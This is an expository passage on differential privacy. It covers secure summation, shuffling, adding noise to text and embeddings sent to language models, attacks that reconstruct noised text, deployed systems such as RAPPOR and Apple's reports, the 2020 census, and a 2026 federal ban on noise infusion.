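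If the record has a length of at most 1 and the outcome lies between −1 and 1, replacing one person moves the list of sums a distance of at most about 2.12. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 10^−5, each sum then needs noise with a standard deviation of about 15. With 10,000 people, this noise causes an error of 0.0015 in each average. The average square of a typical feature is at most 0.071, and the error is about 2% of that limit. If each phone added the same kind of noise to protect its own list of products, the error would be 0.15, about twice the limit.

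The masks require whole numbers, so phones round their values and draw whole-number noise. The sum of such noise does not always follow the same kind of distribution as each phone's noise, so the privacy proof must cover the sum itself.

The main drawback is less flexibility. The collector can reuse the noisy sums without increasing ε, but it has no table of records to train other models on. Answering a new question about the data requires a new sum, and the privacy losses add up by composition. Training a neural network this way takes a new sum of clipped gradients at every step. This is DP-SGD without a trusted trainer, and people's phones have to keep their raw data and stay available throughout training.

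### When contributors drop out or collude

If some phones lose their connection before sending a message, their shares of the noise are missing from the total. Collusion has the same effect on privacy, because contributors who work with the collector can tell it how much noise they added, and it can subtract that noise. The following table shows the effect on the example with 10,000 patients, where the target was ε = 0.5 with δ = 10^−5.

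| Share of contributors whose noise is missing or known | Remaining noise in the sum (standard deviation) | ε for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 12.6 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| All but one person | 0.14 | 160 |

The guarantee weakens slowly at first because the standard deviation of the total noise depends on the square root of the number of honest contributors. The designers can plan for losses by doubling the variance of each phone's share of the noise, which raises the share's standard deviation from 0.141 to 0.2. The full guarantee then holds as long as at least half of the contributors are honest and stay connected. If all of them do, the total has about 41% more noise than it needs.

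The masks also fail if a phone drops out after agreeing on them with the others, because its half of each mask is then missing and the total is meaningless. Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published a solution in 2017, in which each phone splits the secrets behind its masks into pieces and gives the pieces to other phones. If a phone disappears, the collector can remove its leftover masks once enough of the remaining phones combine their pieces, which a small group cannot do alone.

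*Dropout-Robust Mechanisms for Differentially Private and Fully Decentralized Mean Estimation* (2025) takes another approach, in which participants calculate an average without a central server. They use independent noise, which stays in the result, and cancelling noise, which, like the masks, disappears when everyone's contributions are added. If a participant drops out, some cancelling noise may remain, but its variance is limited, so it adds a limited error instead of destroying the result.

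The proof depends on how much the noise would have to change for a different record to produce the same messages. Suppose one patient's record changes by a distance of 2. Without the cancelling noise, that patient's independent noise would have to change by 2 to make up the difference. The cancelling noise links the participants, so the change can be spread across all of them, and with 10,000 people each person's independent noise needs to change by only 0.0002.

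For Gaussian noise, the privacy loss depends on the sum of the squared changes. One change of 2 gives 4, while 10,000 changes of 0.0002 give 0.0004. Since the total is 10,000 times smaller, each person can use independent noise with a standard deviation 100 times smaller. In practice they need somewhat more, because spreading the difference also requires changing the cancelling noise, and those changes are easier to detect when the cancelling noise has a small variance. An attacker who controls some of the participants knows their noise, so the difference can be spread only across the honest ones.

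### Mixing the reports

Shuffling keeps the individual reports but hides who sent them. Each person randomizes their record and sends the result to an intermediary called a shuffler. The shuffler removes names, network addresses and arrival times, puts the reports in random order, and passes the batch to the collector. If the reports are encrypted with the collector's key, the shuffler cannot read them.

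The simplest case is a yes-or-no question. Randomized response is the same as having each person answer by coin toss with probability 2 / (e^ε₀ + 1) and otherwise tell the truth, where ε₀ is the epsilon of a single report. After shuffling, the collector learns only how many people answered yes. The random answers make this number vary, which hides the effect of any one person's true answer. A larger crowd produces more random answers, so each person can tell the truth more often.

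Vitaly Feldman, Audra McMillan and Kunal Talwar proved a general formula for this effect, which researchers call privacy amplification. If n people send in reports that are each ε₀-DP, the shuffled batch is (ε, δ)-DP with

ε = ln(1 + (e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1) × (8 × √(e^ε₀ × ln(4/δ) / n) + 8e^ε₀/n)).

The formula holds as long as ε₀ is at most ln(n / (16 × ln(2/δ))). With δ = 10^−5 and ε₀ = 1, ε is about 0.2 for a batch of 10,000 reports and about 0.02 for a batch of a million.

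The health agency wanted to count cases of a disease among a million people at ε = 0.5. Without shuffling, randomized response gave the count a standard deviation of about 2,000. With shuffling, the formula allows each report an ε₀ of about 6.2, so only about 3,900 people toss a coin and everyone else tells the truth. The standard deviation falls to about 45. A trusted holder could reduce it to 2.8. Part of this gap remains because the formula is an upper bound, and exact calculations for this question would allow fewer coin tosses.

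The formula applies to any method of randomizing records, including the half-sphere method for records with many features. The table compares four ways to estimate the average of 14 features with a privacy noise of 0.01 on each, when the published result has ε = 0.5 and δ = 10^−5. The last column shows ε if someone can see each person's report before the reports are added or mixed.

| Method | Records needed | ε of a single report |
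|---|---|---|
| Trusted holder adds the noise | 1,410 | No protection |
| Secure summation with small shares of noise | 1,410 | 36 |
| Half-sphere method with shuffling | 20,000 | 2.6 |
| Half-sphere method alone | 250,000 | 0.5 |

Secure summation needs the fewest records but offers almost no protection if the masks fail. Shuffling needs about 14 times as many, but if the shuffler secretly works with the collector, the guarantee weakens only to ε₀, which is 2.6 in this example. Even then, any report is at most about 13 times as likely under one record as under another.

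Collusion among contributors weakens shuffling gradually, as it does secure summation. People who tell the collector which reports are theirs no longer help hide the others, so the formula counts only the remaining contributors. In the count of disease cases, ε rises from 0.5 to about 0.65 if half of the million people collude, and to about 1.1 if 90% do. Dropouts have the same effect if they leave before reporting, but a shuffler can wait until it has enough reports before releasing the batch.

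Shuffling does not protect records with almost no noise, such as those in Fukuchi's method. With a million reports and δ = 10^−5, the shuffling formula holds only up to an ε₀ of about 8.5. If each of the 14 measurements in a record differs from the original by only 0.001, anyone who knows a few of a patient's true values can find the matching row and read the rest, whatever order the rows are in.

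The reports must also not identify any smaller group. If each report names the patient's hospital ward, patients are hidden only among others from the same ward, and a ward with 20 patients is too small for the formula to apply. The phone has to randomize the ward along with the rest of the record, or leave it out.

Unlike secure summation, shuffling gives the collector a table of individual reports. The privacy guarantee covers the whole shuffled batch, so the collector can split and reuse it without increasing ε.

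## Adding noise to text and embeddings before a language model sees them

Anyone who types a message into a chatbot reveals it to the company that runs the model. Training the model with gradient noise does not prevent this, because it protects only the training data. The person's device could add noise to the message before sending it, and a company could collect the noisy messages to train new models.

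Recent results with noised text depend heavily on the task. *PrivTune* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on noised text scored close to zero on ROUGE-L, a measure of how much generated text overlaps with a reference answer. Replacing words harms classification less, so in *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (2025), the accuracy of BERT, a small language model, rose only slightly as ε increased and the noise decreased.

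### Why words are hard to noise

A phone can use the range of possible ages, 0 to 100, to decide how much noise will hide an age, but words have no natural numerical range. For a vocabulary of 400,000 words, the phone could use randomized response and treat each word as one of 400,000 possible answers to a question. At ε = 10, it would keep the true word 5% of the time and otherwise pick another word uniformly at random, so "hockey" would be as likely to become "mortgage" as "football".

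The words in a document are also related, so if a message mentions insulin and blood sugar, a reader can guess the diagnosis even if noise has replaced it. And a chatbot has to answer one particular message, so the errors from the noise cannot cancel out as they do in an average over thousands of people.

### From word to vector and back

Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations*, made replacements more likely to be close in meaning. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector (a list of numbers) and place words with similar uses near each other. Their method handles each word separately:

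1. Look up the word's vector in a public table.
2. Add a noise vector with a random direction and a random length. The length averages n/ε, where n is the number of values in each vector.
3. Output the word whose vector is nearest to the result.

With 50 values per word and ε = 10, the noise has an average length of 5. With 300 values, it averages 30.

Feyisetan and colleagues ran the method 1,000 times on each word. At a setting that left words unchanged about 5% of the time on average, "hockey" became words such as "futsal" and "broomball". At a setting that left 30% unchanged, the outputs included "nhl" and "hockey" itself. Much stronger noise destroys the meaning. A sample output in *A Comparative Analysis of Word-Level Metric Differential Privacy* (2024), at ε = 1 with 300 values per word, includes the sequence "expectable chakra grandparent gored magritte".

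### A guarantee that depends on distance

The method satisfies distance-based privacy, also called metric differential privacy, which researchers first developed for location data. For any two words w and w′ and any output y,

Pr[M(w) = y] ≤ e^(ε × d(w, w′)) × Pr[M(w′) = y],

where d(w, w′) is the straight-line distance between the two words' vectors.

The density of the noise falls by a factor of e^ε for each unit increase in the noise vector's length, so the proof is the same as for Laplace noise, except that the distance between the two words' vectors replaces the gap between two ages. Choosing the nearest word is post-processing, because the table of vectors is public.

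The protection therefore ranges from strong for similar words to little for dissimilar ones. At ε = 10, if "hockey" and "football" were 0.2 apart, any given output would be at most 7.4 times as likely for one word as for the other. For two words 3 apart, the limit is about 10 trillion times. The method can therefore hide which sport a message mentions but still reveal that the message is about sport. *STAMP* (2026), which protects the text that users send to remote models, describes this weaker guarantee as particularly well suited to text.

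Ordinary local differential privacy is the special case of distance-based privacy in which every pair of different words is exactly 1 apart. With real embeddings, ε is a rate per unit of distance, and the unit is arbitrary. Multiplying every vector by 10 and reducing ε from 10 to 1 leaves every output probability unchanged. Multiplying ε by the largest distance between any two words gives an ordinary guarantee. If every vector has length 1, that distance is at most 2, so a distance-based ε of 10 guarantees an ordinary ε of 20. Feyisetan and colleagues state that they do not claim a guarantee in the classical sense.

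They recommend choosing ε by measuring how the method behaves with a particular table. With 50 values per word and ε = 5, every word had at least 300 different outputs in 1,000 runs, and none stayed unchanged more than half the time. They also tested whether an auditing program could identify users whose search queries had trained a model. With 300 values per word, the program did no better than chance at ε = 23. At ε = 52, it identified half of these users and flagged no one else.

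### The privacy loss of a 50-word message

If a phone randomizes each word of a 50-word message with a typical ε of 10, the whole message has an ε of 500 by composition. An output can then be up to e^500 times as likely under one message as under another, a factor with 218 digits. The tighter accounting used for DP-SGD would help little, because it relies on each step having a small privacy loss.

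With distance-based privacy, the privacy loss for a whole message is at most ε times the sum of the distances between corresponding words. If ε is 10 and every word vector has length 1, two 50-word messages that differ in every word can have a total distance of up to 100, and so a privacy loss of up to 1,000. If they differ in only one word, by a distance of 0.2, the loss is at most 2. The guarantee can therefore be meaningful for a single word even when it is almost worthless for the whole message.

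Lowering the message's ordinary ε from 500 to 10 would leave 0.2 for each word. For vectors of length 1 with 300 values, the noise would then average 3,000 in length, and the output would be essentially random.

Real documents are often longer. Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, used reviews that averaged 209 words, so an ε of 10 per word adds up to 2,086 for the average review. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026) notes that some methods report ε per token and others for a larger unit of text, so the stated values are not directly comparable.

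### Objections to word-by-word noise

*The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum, 2022) argues that these word-level methods have weaker guarantees than they appear to. The output always has as many words as the input. A 50-word output can therefore only come from a 50-word original, so no finite ε can cover texts of different lengths.

They also argue that the distance measure hides how the privacy loss grows. Moving "today" from the start of a sentence to the end shifts every word in between, so the measured distance between the two versions grows with sentence length, even though the difference in style is the same. The actual privacy bound is therefore weaker for longer sentences, while the stated ε stays constant.

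The noise damages grammar as well, because the method ignores neighbouring words. At ε = 8, 17% of words changed part of speech, such as from noun to verb. But word order never changes, and sentence structure alone can identify a writer.

Mattern and colleagues tested this on 10,000 film reviews written by ten people. They trained one classifier to identify the author and another to tell positive reviews from negative ones. In the table, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The last row shows their alternative, in which the language model GPT-2 paraphrases the review.

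| Version of the reviews | Author, attacker trained on originals | Author, attacker trained on altered reviews | Sentiment, trained on altered reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Word noise, ε = 10 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Word noise, ε = 6 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| GPT-2 paraphrase | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

The noise seems to hide authors well if the attacker trains only on original reviews. But an attacker who knows the method can add noise to other reviews and train on those, which raises the author score at ε = 10 from 0.28 to 0.90. At ε = 6, the noise damaged the useful information more than the identifying information, cutting the sentiment score by more than two thirds and the author score by less than half.

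### Three alternatives

Researchers have since tried changing what gets noised and having the user's device correct some of the resulting errors. *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting* (Utpala, Hooker and Chen, 2023) introduces DP-Prompt, which has a language model rewrite the whole document. *Split-and-Denoise* (Mai, Yan and colleagues, 2023) adds noise to the vectors that a language model uses internally and cleans up the result on the device. *InferDPT* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) sends a noised prompt to a powerful remote model and uses a small local model to repair its answer.

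| Method | What is noised | What the device sends | Unit protected | ε | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-Prompt | The choice of each token in a paraphrase | The paraphrase (or the raw text, if the paraphrasing model is remote) | Whole document | Not reported | None in sentiment with ChatGPT, large with local models |
| Split-and-Denoise | Each token's vector | Noisy vectors | One token, by distance | 0.001 to 500, depending on the model | 4% to 5% of accuracy on average |
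| InferDPT | The choice of a replacement for each token | The noised prompt | One token, within a list of candidates | 1 to 3 in the main quality tests | Similarity to human writing falls from 0.67 to 0.59 on news at ε = 3 |

### Rewriting the whole document

A language model gives every possible next token a score and picks one at random, favouring high scores. A setting called temperature makes the choice more random. If the program clips all scores to a fixed range, this random choice is differentially private, and a paraphrase of n tokens has a total ε of

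2 × n × (width of the range) / temperature.

For 150 tokens, a range of 10 and a temperature of 1.5, ε is 2,000. Reducing ε to 1 would require a temperature of 3,000, at which the model would choose tokens almost uniformly at random. Unlike word-by-word noise, paraphrasing can change the length and structure of a text, but a useful paraphrase still has a very large ε.

Utpala and colleagues therefore measured privacy with attacks. When ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases, a sentiment classifier did as well on them as on the originals. An attacker who trained on paraphrases still identified who wrote film reviews with a score of about 0.89 out of 1, compared with 0.99 for the originals. For business reviews, the score fell from 0.97 to about 0.74. These tests required sending the raw reviews to ChatGPT's provider, which Utpala and colleagues acknowledge defeats the purpose of local privacy.

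Models that users can run themselves did worse. With the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5, run with clipped scores and a temperature of 1.5, the sentiment score on film reviews was 0.52 and the author score was 0.13. Both are close to what guessing would give with two sentiments and ten authors.

Paraphrasing also hides style better than facts. In one example, ChatGPT's version of a restaurant review still mentioned the seared tuna, the $8 cocktail and the $3.25 club soda. Utpala and colleagues warn that bank details or zip codes could also survive paraphrasing.

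Mattern and colleagues' GPT-2 paraphraser has a similar privacy proof, which requires all scores to lie between 0 and 1. With scores in that range, their strictest setting, an ε of 0.05 per token, would make no token more than about 5% more likely than any other, and the output would be nearly random. But at this setting, their paraphrases of film reviews were more fluent than the originals by a standard measure. The experiment therefore cannot have kept the scores in the required range, so the stated ε does not apply.

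### Noising vectors and cleaning up the answer

In Split-and-Denoise, the user's device converts each token to a vector, adds distance-based noise and sends the noisy vectors to a server. The server runs the rest of the language model and returns one vector that represents the whole text. A smaller model on the device then corrects this vector. The server cannot make the same correction because only the device knows the noise it added. The server's owner trains the smaller model beforehand on public text with artificial noise.

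Mai and colleagues report average accuracy losses of 4.3% for BERT models, 4.5% for T5 and 5.3% for GPT-2. A simple attack that looks up the nearest token recovered less than 1% of tokens from BERT vectors at ε values up to 500. T5 needed a much smaller ε to resist the attack, so the same ε can give the two models very different protection.

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. In two of the four tasks, always giving the more common answer would be nearly 70% accurate, and many of the results with noise are between 68% and 70%. On one of those tasks, GPT-2 scored only 0.54 to 0.58 on another measure, where guessing scores 0.5.

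In the T5 results, most of the accuracy that remained after adding noise probably came from the correcting model on the user's own device, not from the server. Accuracy was almost the same at ε = 0.001 as at ε = 1. At 0.001, the noise added to each vector of the smallest T5 model has an average length of about 512,000, so the server receives almost no information about the text. The correcting model receives both the noisy vectors and the noise, which together reveal the original vectors.

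The method produces vectors for tasks such as classification and does not yet generate text. A model that generates text chooses each token based on the earlier ones, so errors would accumulate.

### Letting a local model repair the output

InferDPT replaces each token of a document with a random one, favouring tokens with nearby vectors. The user sends the noised document to a remote model with an ordinary instruction, such as a request to continue the text. The model's answer fits the noised document rather than the original, but it often contains useful phrases. A small model on the user's device, which can see the original, uses those phrases to write a continuation that fits it.

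Tong and colleagues tested this on passages of 50 tokens, with GPT-4 as the remote model and a 3.9-gigabyte version of Vicuna as the local one. They scored the continuations on similarity to human writing, with higher scores being better.

| Text | Local model alone | InferDPT, ε = 3 | GPT-4 with the original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Wikipedia | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
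| Scientific papers | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.74 |

The noised prompt provided most of the benefit of GPT-4 on news, but for scientific papers it improved only slightly on the local model. Tong and colleagues suggest that their method loses information because it deletes tokens, including many names, that are not on a list of 11,000 common ones.

The paper says that privacy risk does not accumulate because the method randomizes each token only once. That is true for a single token, but by composition a 50-token passage at ε = 3 per token would have a total ε of 150. Even the per-token figure is incomplete, because the program first draws up a random list of candidates around the true token, and the proof compares only tokens on that list. The proof does not limit what the choice of list reveals about the true token.

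A low ε can give little protection if it covers only part of a text. CusText+, an older method, leaves common words such as "the" unchanged and replaces each remaining word with one from a list of about 20 that includes the original. Tong and colleagues found that an attacker could recover 40% of the original tokens from CusText+ output even at ε = 0.01. With their own method at ε = 6, an attacker with ten guesses per token recovered less than 10%.

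### Training on privatized text

A classifier can score well on noised text even if it has learned very little. Meisenbacher and colleagues trained classifiers on 17,295 business reviews noised with SanText, a method that replaces words with similar ones. The total ε was 208 for each review, or about 1 per word. They then asked language models to restore the originals, with three pairs of noised and original reviews as examples. The table shows the results as percentages.

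| Version of the reviews | Sentiment | Author, attacker trained on originals | Author, attacker trained on altered reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.7 | 95.0 | Not applicable |
| SanText | 93.2 | 43.2 | 82.9 |
| SanText, then GPT-4o mini | 95.3 | 32.8 | 68.6 |
| SanText, then Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.8 | 57.6 | 79.2 |

With SanText, measured sentiment accuracy fell by only 2.5 points, to 93.2%, and was the same at all three privacy levels and in every repeated run. This would happen if most reviews were positive and the classifier labelled every review positive. If so, the noise hid the sentiment completely, even though it left the reviewers easy to identify.

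Restoration with GPT-4o mini improved both usefulness and privacy. The model received only the noised reviews and the examples, so by the post-processing theorem it could not weaken the guarantee for the other reviews. It made the remaining sentiment easier for a classifier to detect and replaced much of each author's style with its own. Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore recommend restoring noised text this way before releasing it.

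However, sentiment is an easy test. *LLMs as Linguistic Chameleons* (2026) observes that many differentially private text methods stay useful by protecting only less important parts of the text, or by working on tasks that do not depend on fine details.

Some developers skip calibrated noise and have a language model rewrite the training records. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) found that rewriting gave a relatively balanced trade-off between privacy and the trained model's abilities. Telling the rewriting model to protect privacy improved the privacy ranking of every model tested, and larger models generally ranked higher. These rankings are based on measured leakage, so they set no upper bound on what a better attack could find. Apple avoids collecting real messages by sending synthetic ones to phones. Each phone then reports, with added noise, which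 synthetic messages most resemble its owner's.

### How much of the original can be recovered

A restored text can be closer to the original in meaning even when it hides the author better. For each original review, Meisenbacher and colleagues ranked all the altered reviews by similarity in meaning. The correct match was on average in the top 8% with SanText alone, and in the top 3% after GPT-4o mini had restored the reviews.

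Noise on the embedding of a whole text can also offer less protection than it seems to. Many systems store such embeddings in searchable databases, and a common defence adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each value. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that removes some of the noise before reconstructing the text, and needs only one noisy embedding of each text. It scored about 154% higher than an earlier attack on matching sequences of words, and 32% to 60% higher on two other measures of overlap.

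This attack does not contradict differential privacy, because nobody calibrated that noise to a useful ε. By Balle and Wang's lower bound, the noise has an ε of at least 20,000 for embeddings of length 1. For a typical embedding, which has 768 values, the noise vector has a length of about 0.28, but it would need a length of about 390 to achieve ε = 0.5 at δ = 10^−5.

Low recovery doesn't prove privacy either. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026), reconstructed texts had a ROUGE-L score below 0.25 even at a distance-based ε of 75, but that result applies only to the attack tested. Different attacks can also rank the same methods differently. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* compared DP-Prompt with another rewriting method, DP-MLM, on a set of short texts, and their ranking depended on whether the attacker used a language model or compared embeddings.

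*Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) randomizes the letters of sensitive words and relies on a language model to restore the harmless ones. Language models differed in how much they recovered at the same ε, so the paper recommends setting ε by testing against a strong model. A stronger model released later could still recover more from noised prompts that have already left the device.

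*On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization* (2024) instead calculates how often the best possible attack would succeed. It assumes the attacker knows the randomization method, how common each word is, and how likely each noised context is given each possible original word. Real attackers can only estimate those probabilities, but better language models make their estimates more accurate.

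## Systems that add noise before release

Noising text is still mostly a research topic, but companies have been collecting simpler kinds of noised data from people's devices since 2014. Their experience shows how hard it is to keep ε low when the same people send reports every day, and it helps explain why Google has moved towards adding noise on its servers.

### RAPPOR in Chrome

Google's Chrome browser was the first widely used product to add differentially private noise on people's own devices. Malicious software often changes a browser's home page without the user's permission, and Google wanted to know which unfamiliar pages were spreading. Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova describe the system in *RAPPOR* (2014).

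A home page can be any web address, so Chrome could not simply use randomized response on a fixed list of answers. Instead, it turned the address into a row of bits, all of them 0 except for two. Public formulas called hash functions picked the positions of the two 1s, so the same address always produced the same row. Chrome then randomized the row in two layers. With settings that the researchers used in their experiments, the layers work as follows:

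1. For each bit, the browser keeps the true value with probability 1/2 and otherwise replaces it with the result of a coin toss. It stores this noisy row and reuses it whenever it reports that address.
2. For each report, the browser randomizes the stored row again. It sends a 1 with probability 75% if the stored bit is 1, and with probability 50% if the stored bit is 0.

Because of the first layer, someone who averages thousands of reports from one browser can work out the stored row, but not the true one. The rows for two addresses differ in at most four bits, and each stored bit is at most three times as likely under one address as under the other. The stored row is therefore at most 81 times as likely, which gives an ε of about 4.4 however many reports the browser sends. The second layer lowers the ε of any single report to about 1.1. It also prevents Google from using the stored row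 to track a browser from one report to the next.

This limit of 4.4 holds only while the address stays the same, because a new address gets a new stored row. Erlingsson and colleagues also warn about values that change predictably, such as a person's age in days. Each day's value would get fresh noise, and a collector who knows how the values are related could combine the reports.

From about 14 million reports, the researchers identified 31 unexpected home pages that were common among users. Rarer pages were much harder to find because, with the settings above, the random error in the estimated share of 1s at a given position is about 0.1 percentage points, or 15,000 people out of 14 million. A page that had spread to 3,000 browsers would not stand out from that error. In 2017 a Google team proposed Prochlo, a system that shuffles reports so that each one needs less noise. Google has since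 retired RAPPOR.

### Apple's daily reports

In 2016, Apple began collecting noised statistics from the iPhones and Macs of users who had agreed to share data. To count emoji, for example, a phone uses a hash function to turn an emoji into a row of bits with a single 1. The phone flips each bit with probability 1 / (1 + e^(ε/2)), which is 12% at ε = 4, and sends the result. Apple adds up the rows from many phones and corrects the totals for the flips.

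Apple did not at first say what ε it used, so Tang, Korolova and colleagues examined the Mac software. In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017), they report an ε of 1 or 2 for each item sent. But a Mac could send many items, and the total ε for the four kinds of data Apple had announced could reach 16 a day. The software renewed this allowance every day, so by composition the limit after a year was 5,840, which is too large to be a meaningful guarantee.

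Apple objected to how the researchers added up the privacy losses. It argued that different kinds of data should not count towards one total, and that it discarded identifying details such as IP addresses, so it could not link a person's reports over time. The first argument is weak, because composition holds whether or not the kinds of data are related. The second is stronger, since an attacker who cannot tell which reports came from the same phone cannot combine them. But users must trust Apple to discard the identifiers, and the local model is supposed to work without a trusted collector.

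In December 2017 Apple published a description of the system, and its documentation gives these limits:

| Data | ε per report | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji | 4 | 1 |
| Search suggestions | 4 | 2 |
| New words | 8 | 2 |
| Types of health data that a user edits | 2 | 1 |

These add up to 30 a day, almost twice the total that Tang and colleagues had criticized. Much of the protection depends on keeping reports unlinked. A single emoji report leaves hundreds of plausible candidates, but if Apple could link a week of reports about the same emoji, it could usually identify that emoji among about 2,600.

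### Votes on synthetic messages

Apple also wanted to improve features that summarize email, which requires realistic examples of what people write. Noising the emails themselves would have been almost useless, because the privacy loss adds up with every word. In April 2025 Apple announced a method in which phones send votes instead of text:

1. A language model writes many synthetic messages, such as an invitation to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30.
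2. Apple converts each message into an embedding and sends the embeddings to phones whose owners share analytics.
3. Each phone compares them with embeddings of a few of its owner's recent emails and picks the closest match.
4. The phone adds noise to its choice and sends only that.
5. Apple adds up the votes. It can use the most popular messages for training or testing, or write variations on them and hold another vote.

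A vote is much easier to protect than an email, because the phone has to hide only which item it picked from a list, however long the email is. With a list of 1,000 messages and the same noise as the emoji system, with ε = 4, about 180,000 phones would be enough to estimate each message's share of the votes with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points.

The method can identify which topics and styles are common, but it cannot produce a phrase that the language model never wrote. Each additional vote from a phone adds to that phone's total ε. Apple did not state what ε it uses in its announcement.

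### Protected servers

Even a well-designed local system produces far more error than a trusted data holder would. A company can avoid most of this error by adding noise once to the combined result, but users then have to trust it with their original data. Google addresses this by running the computation on servers whose behaviour outsiders can check.

In federated learning, phones train a shared model on their own data and send back updates instead of the data. Google has used this method for years to train its phone keyboard's language models, adding noise to the combined updates. Phones are slow, though, and many are switched off or have too little memory to take part. Users also had no direct way to confirm what Google's servers did with the updates.

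In October 2026, Katharine Daly and Daniel Ramage announced a replacement in Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. The replacement moves computation from the phones to the server, which they say makes training faster and more accurate and lets more devices take part. The server uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to read.

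In systems of this kind, the processor signs a statement that identifies the program it is running. A phone encrypts its data so that only an approved program can decrypt it, and outside experts can inspect that program's code. If the code adds the correct noise and releases nothing else, users no longer have to rely on Google's word. At each training step, the program only has to hide any one person's influence on the combined update, so it needs about as little noise as a trusted trainer would.

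Users still have to trust the processor. In 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD chips using inexpensive equipment attached to the memory. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the company running a data centre has. Such an attack could therefore expose the original data, which adding noise on each user's device would prevent.

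### Noise in the 2020 census

The US Census Bureau used the central model for the 2020 census, collecting people's true answers and adding noise to the tables it produced from them. Until then it had relied mainly on swapping, which exchanges details between households in different places. Swapping turned out to be a weak defence. According to The Markup, the Bureau found in a test that it could reconstruct the location, sex, age and ethnicity of 46% of the population. It could identify more than 52 million people by linking the results to commercial databases.

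In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines argues that the Bureau tried several methods that prevented the attack and picked differential privacy because it kept the statistics most useful, not because its mathematics was elegant. The Bureau also chose a high ε to preserve accuracy. For the tables used to draw voting districts, ε was 17.14 for data about people, with δ = 10^−10. That permits an outcome to become about 28 million times as likely when one person's data changes, although the figure covers all tables and levels of geography combined.

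The Bureau's TopDown Algorithm added whole-number Gaussian noise to counts for the nation, states, counties and smaller areas, down to single blocks. Some of the noisy counts were negative, and the counts for small areas did not add up to those for the larger areas containing them. The algorithm therefore worked down from the national level, choosing non-negative whole numbers that were close to the noisy counts and consistent with the level above.

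This adjustment did not weaken the guarantee, because the program worked from the noisy counts and did not use the individual answers again. The exceptions were a few figures the Bureau kept exact, including each state's total population and the number of housing units in each block. The guarantee does not cover what those figures reveal.

But the adjustment did introduce bias. A block with no members of an ethnic group is as likely to get a noisy count of −2 as +2. Raising the −2 to zero while leaving the +2 alone makes the average too high. Since the total for the larger area is already fixed, the program has to subtract the excess from other counts in that area.

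Suppose a county has 500 members of a group, five in each of 100 blocks, and none in its other 1,000 blocks. The program adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to each block's count, then finds the closest non-negative counts that add up to 500. Before rounding to whole numbers, the 100 blocks where the group lives end up with about 316 people on average, or 3.2 each instead of 5. The other 184 appear in blocks where no member of the group lives. The county total is right, but the group looks more evenly spread than it is.

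The noisy counts don't have this bias, and the Bureau published them in 2023 after researchers asked for them. John Abowd, who led the adoption of differential privacy as the Bureau's chief scientist, thought the researchers had missed a larger problem. In *Noisy Measurements Are Important* (2023), he argues that the Bureau should reconsider which tables it publishes. With fewer and better-chosen tables, it could release the noisy counts directly, avoid the bias, and tell users how uncertain each figure is.

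### The 2026 ban on noise

On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department banned noise from new official statistics. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), also called DAO 216-26, applies to the department's Census Bureau and Bureau of Economic Analysis. It defines "noise infusion" as adding random values to entries in a dataset and declares any use of it "inconsistent with the Department's policies".

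The order leaves the agencies two kinds of protection. They should normally use coarsening, which means publishing less detail by rounding figures, combining groups or giving ranges. As a last resort, they can use suppression, or withholding figures. The order does not override any law, so the agencies still have to keep people's answers confidential.

The ban covers noise on records as well as noise on tables. The Census Bureau has used input noise since 2002 in its Quarterly Workforce Indicators. It multiplies the figures in each employer's records by a secret random factor before computing any totals. This is a form of input perturbation, but it does not satisfy differential privacy, because a factor close to 1 leaves the employer's approximate size visible. BEA had also researched noise infusion and was about to adopt it when the order came.

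Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, reports that the Census Bureau has since interpreted the order as counting swapping as noise, along with synthetic data used as the final protection for a published product. The Bureau still allows random rounding in some products, though not in the 2030 census. Random rounding is a poor substitute for calibrated noise. If an agency rounds counts to a multiple of 5, choosing the direction at random so that the result is right on average, a true count of 4 becomes 0 a fifth of the time, but a true count of 5 never does. Differential privacy would therefore require a δ of at least 0.2, whatever the value of ε.

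### Reasons and supporters

The department's main reason is accuracy. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says that noise had raised concerns that statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. A Commerce spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate use" of noise had undermined confidence in the department's products, but did not respond to a request for specific examples (NPR report carried by Connecticut Public, *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, 2026).

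Brookings' *What's the noise?* explains that supporters also consider coarsening easier to understand. Readers can see that a table gives ages in ten-year bands, but they cannot see how far noise has moved a particular count. At a statistics conference in August, officials added that the balance between accuracy and confidentiality is a policy decision. Hart, head of the Data Foundation, a research group, agreed that Census staff had long presented the choice of ε as technical when it was partly a political judgment about acceptable risk.

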